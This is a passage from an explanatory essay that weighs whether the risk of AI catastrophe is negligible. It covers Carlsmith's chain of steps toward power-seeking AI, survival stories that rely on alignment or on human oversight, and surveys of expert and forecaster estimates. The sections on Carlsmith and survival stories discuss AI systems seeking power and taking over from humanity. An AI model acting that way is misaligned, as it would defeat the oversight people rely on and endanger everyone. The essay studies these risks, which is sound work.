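Objections to the two premises still count against the routes that depend on them. If no machine could ever match human intelligence, a takeover by a power-seeking AI would be much less likely and people would remain necessary in more kinds of work, but the danger from engineered diseases would hardly change. If people keep control of how AI reproduces, machines are unlikely to go feral, but an obedient AI could still replace workers or help a terrorist.

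A defender of the dependence claim might widen the displacement premise to cover every way machines could end up in control. Power-seeking and gradual disempowerment would then no longer be exceptions. But the best objection to the original premise is that people breed AI as they breed cattle, and this would not refute the wider premise because it applies only to natural selection. Misuse by people would still be an exception.

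Without the dependence claim, refuting both premises shows only that the risk is lower than the two-premise argument implies. To show that the risk is negligible, a sceptic would need a separate reason to think each of the other routes extremely unlikely, and their combined probability would have to be small enough to ignore.

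## Whether the remaining probability is negligible

A sceptic who doubts both premises still has to estimate the remaining risk. This is the chance that both premises hold and lead to catastrophe, plus the chance of catastrophe by other routes.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% confident that at least one premise is false, which leaves a 10% chance that both are true. If catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening when both are true, and the other routes together carry a risk of 0.1%, the total risk is about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for more confident sceptics.

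| Confidence that a premise fails | Risk through the premises | Risk by other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.09% | about 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% | about 1 in 170 |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.1% | about 1 in 670 |
| 99.9999% | 0.00005% | 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The inputs are invented, but other inputs give the same pattern. Greater confidence that a premise fails lowers the total only as far as the probability of the other routes. To bring the total below one in a million, this sceptic would have to be more than 99.9998% sure that a premise fails, and would also need a separate argument that the other routes are just as unlikely.

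People are sometimes right to be that sure. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket can be more than 99.9998% sure that it won't win the jackpot, because the odds come from counting the possible tickets. But confidence that nobody will ever build a dangerous machine has to come from an argument that could be wrong.

### When the argument may be flawed

If Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument is right, the risk through the two premises is zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a zero at face value. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability *if the argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the probability that matters is:

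P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

Suppose an argument implies that the risk from AI is one in a million. There is only a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, but if it does, the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the argument's estimate to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

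A 1% chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill patients. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

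Their main example is particle physics. Before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists calculated that its chance of turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion a year. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

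Later claims about the safety of CERN's collider were stronger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which one of the physicists behind the collider's safety analysis spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the bound on the risk fell to one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a sceptic may fairly reply that the risk would be tiny even if their own reasoning failed, but they would need to support that claim too. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw must be below one in 10,000 to keep the total under about two in a million.

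Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise a risk estimate near zero much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning lowers estimates near 100%, so it counts equally against certainty that AI will kill everybody.

They also accept that nobody can remove the chance of error completely, but a second, independent argument reduces it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. In the example above, the risk then falls from one in 2,000 to about one in 170,000. Sceptics have fairly independent arguments, since the case against the computing-power premise has little to do with how people breed AI. But one argument can make up for a flaw in the other only for dangers that require both premises, which excludes misuse.

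### Chains of premises

Another way to reach a number is to split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the computing power of the brain, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened by 2070:

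1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that people are tempted to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
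6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Using low and high values for each step gives a range from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

This figure covers only one of the routes that the two-premise argument leaves out. It excludes misuse and every other catastrophe that does not center on power-seeking.

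Eliezer Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates of this kind, which he says commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". People dislike giving probabilities close to 100%, so every added step lowers the product. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, while ten steps at 98% multiply to 82%, and few people can reliably tell a 90% step from a 98% one. When people estimate a late step, they also forget how much they should have learned from the earlier steps. If AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power, for example, the defenses have failed several times, and that should raise the estimated probability that they fail again.

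Carlsmith responded to the objection by recasting the argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this protected much against bias, partly because he was by then so used to thinking in six steps. There is also an opposite bias, which makes a detailed story more believable than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. This was the sound part of Michael Shermer's complaint about chains of if-then steps.

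Adding up separate paths avoids one fault of a single chain, which is that it counts only one way to arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this on a small scale ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity). Once a transformative AI has taken over, it may be misaligned, or it may be well aligned but impossible to correct. With *p*₁ for the arrival of such an AI, *p*₂ for a takeover, *p*₃ for misalignment and *p*₄ for an aligned AI that people cannot correct:

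p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Even here every path runs through a takeover.

### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask what would have to go right. They find four main ways for humanity to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
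- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** very powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure. In the table, each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

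| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles to each story make the figures in the strong optimist's column unreasonable, and they put the risk at 5% or more. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, much longer than most forecasts do. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI governs while leaving people free in their private lives.

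This is a good way to make a sceptic's confidence explicit. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the total under 5%. Reducing the total to one in a million takes about six barriers that each hold 90% of the time, or twenty that each hold half the time. The checkpoints argument is meant to supply roughly such a set of barriers.

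The barriers would also have to fail independently, which is unlikely if haste or rivalry weakens them all at once. Suppose six barriers each fail 1% of the time in a careful world and 19% of the time in a careless one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time on average, but the chance that all six fail is about one in 43,000 instead of one in a million.

The problem with this method is that its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts from the moderate optimist, who gives every story 50% for lack of a better estimate. Some oversight methods would use aligned AI, which is unavailable once alignment has failed. Correcting for this raises the risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%, and a similar correction for methods that depend on a ban gives about 10.4%. But if one adds a fifth story, also at 50%,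 for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, the risk falls to 3.1%. If that category contains four separate stories, the risk falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible basis for a single figure, or even a range. Giving each story an even chance expresses ignorance, so it isn't evidence of a 6% risk.

Leonard Dung, another philosopher, draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that lists of survival stories tend to overestimate the risk because they miss some ways to survive, while arguments like Carlsmith's tend to underestimate it because they miss some ways to die. He therefore treats the first as giving an upper bound and the second a lower bound. One survival story he thinks was missed is a world with many misaligned superhuman systems, in which the others would stop any one system from taking over. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne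 accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They say that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, it would be odd if the real reason were not among them.

Unlike with friends skipping parties, though, there are no past cases of a species surviving superintelligence to draw on. The bounds also depend on the probabilities that go into them, so if a step is assigned 40% and that figure is too high, the resulting lower bound is not valid.

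### What experts and forecasters estimate

The most careful attempt to collect estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records of predicting world events. They forecast alone and then in teams, and had incentives to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates had hardly moved closer together.

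The participants also forecast AI progress, and they underestimated it. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. This is some reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less, since people who expect AI to stay weak will naturally think it harmless. But the organizers found that people who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk.

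AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. About half of them were asked a general question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that three differently worded questions gave similar results, with medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

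The invitation went to about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Respondents gave similar answers to four different wordings, which partly addresses this objection. But all four asked about something like extinction, so the answers can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had raised the subject.

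*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the results depend on who answers. It describes a poll at Harvard that used nearly the same question. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

The newest forecasts from a standing panel of experts are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel considered a disaster in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is a far lower bar than extinction. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

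| Chance of such a disaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By December 2026, AI had far surpassed the slow scenario's assistant on some kinds of work, but it was not close to the fast scenario on physical tasks. More hopeful forecasters often expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on this scale could happen.

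Individual estimates from the autumn of 2026 run much higher. Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgments, and their conditions differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

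Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks fears of extinction are widely exaggerated, and doubts that AI can invent new concepts or improve itself without people. He gives no probability. He also writes that people could use AI to concentrate power or exercise force, and that failures of control matter, so even he does not treat the dangers of AI as negligible. Yann LeCun did give a probability in 2023, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) records as less than 1%, a range that includes both one in 200 and one in a billion.

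In November 2026, Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models mostly echo what people have written. Counting their answers as 241 more opinions would be a mistake.

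None of these medians is negligible. The lowest estimate of extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38%, is about one in 260, which amounts to 30 million expected deaths. A small minority of the tournament's participants considered the risk negligible, putting it below one in a million or at zero, but far more considered it low.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to get a probability:

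1. From past cases, as an insurer does. But AI has never wiped out a species, and no comparable set of events exists.
2. From a theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. But nobody has a theory that predicts what advanced AI will do.
3. From a forecaster's judgment. But this is only as good as the forecaster's record, and nobody has a record on events like this.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate, because the record comes from events with middling probabilities. Testing whether events they rate at 1 in 1,000 happen that often, rather than 1 time in 10,000, would require thousands of such forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people overestimate very small risks. They object to governments restricting people based on numbers that nobody can justify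 to those who disagree.

This objection is a strong criticism of Hubinger's 10% or Carlsmith's 5%, and the huge spread of answers among researchers supports it. But like Philip Ball's similar complaint, it applies equally to an estimate of one in a million, and a claim of extreme rarity takes more evidence to check than a claim of 10%. Anyone who accepts the objection can call the risk unproven but cannot call it negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call it negligible, so their position is consistent.

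A sceptic might answer that a frightening claim without evidence should be given a probability near zero. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes this position, recommending that scholars "assign low probability" to a catastrophe from superintelligence until somebody produces concrete, replicable evidence. The recommendation covers only the near term, and the paper admits that its data, which end in 2025, do not rule out a later acceleration. Starting near zero is sensible for a claim picked at random, such as that a particular house will burn down tonight. It is less clear that we should assume by default that humanity will stay in control of machines more capable than itself, since that is also a prediction about something that has never happened.

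People have to decide what to do even without trustworthy numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the night before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, when engineers warned that the shuttle might explode. They had no large trials, only imprecise and contested judgment, and launching and waiting were both choices. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of human-level AI have no track record to calibrate them, and suggest using the forecasts to build scenarios. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like September 11, 2001 without first agreeing on the odds. Such planning avoids false precision but still involves probability, because planners have to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to prepare for.

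### Where a threshold might lie

Ord and colleagues show how to calculate a probability threshold from the number of expected deaths one will accept. When they wrote, 6.5 billion people were alive, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths meant a probability of extinction of at most about one in 6.5 million. With eight billion people, the threshold is one in eight million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for an individual. If AI had a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year, the total probability by the end of the century would be about one in 13,500.

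Both calculations count only people now alive. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations might be the greatest part of the harm, and someone who agrees would set the threshold much lower. For comparison, governments spend large sums assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, which Ord and colleagues put at about one in a billion per year.

Whether a risk can be ignored also depends on how much it would cost to reduce. Suppose a society values each life at $1 million, well below the figure American agencies use. Removing a one in a million chance of losing eight billion lives is then worth $8 billion, and removing a one in 2,000 chance is worth $4 trillion. Cheap measures are therefore easily worth their cost even if the risk is very small.

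Delaying AI is different, because a delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths, about the number expected from a one-in-1,300 risk of extinction. If we count only people now alive, an extinction risk of one in 2,000 would not justify that delay, though it would justify a great deal of spending on safety. So a person can reasonably oppose a pause without thinking the risk negligible.

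Some people distrust this style of reasoning because, if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anybody can demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues reply that most invented disasters cancel out. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and there is no known mechanism for either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts figures of a few percent, but it can't persuade someone who thinks those figures are invented too. The better answer to that person is that, unlike the pencil, AI has plausible ways of causing a disaster, such as helping people engineer diseases.

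### The dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle, which Müller and colleagues invoked against evolving AI, is that people should avoid a technology if there is a serious enough chance of very serious harm. Boudry blames it not only for the suspended vaccine but also for the retreat from nuclear energy, which he says avoided trivial amounts of radiation and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He is willing to consider an exception for irreversible catastrophes, based on the "anti-catastrophe principle" allowed by Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and persistent critic of the precautionary principle. Existential risk is the clearest case of such a catastrophe, so the dispute is again about whether the probability is high enough for the exception to apply.

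The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that whether the remaining probability is negligible depends on how many decisions one considers at once. Suppose that each release of a slightly better model carries a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who judges releases one by one will approve each of them, since the risk is tiny and the benefits are real. After 1,000 releases the total risk is about 1%. A regulator who considered all 1,000 together might have refused, and Vredenburgh thinks that the principle does not determine which regulator is right. She expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they have with climate change. The risk could then be negligible in every decision they actually make, even though the total risk is not.

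Precaution can also make things worse. Grossi suggests that fear of nuclear accidents cut off research funding, which left the world running older, less safe reactors. If a ban on advanced AI slowed safety research and then failed, people might face a powerful system with outdated methods of control. The strength of this objection depends on the ban's design. A ban that stopped the largest training runs but funded research on control would avoid most of the problem.
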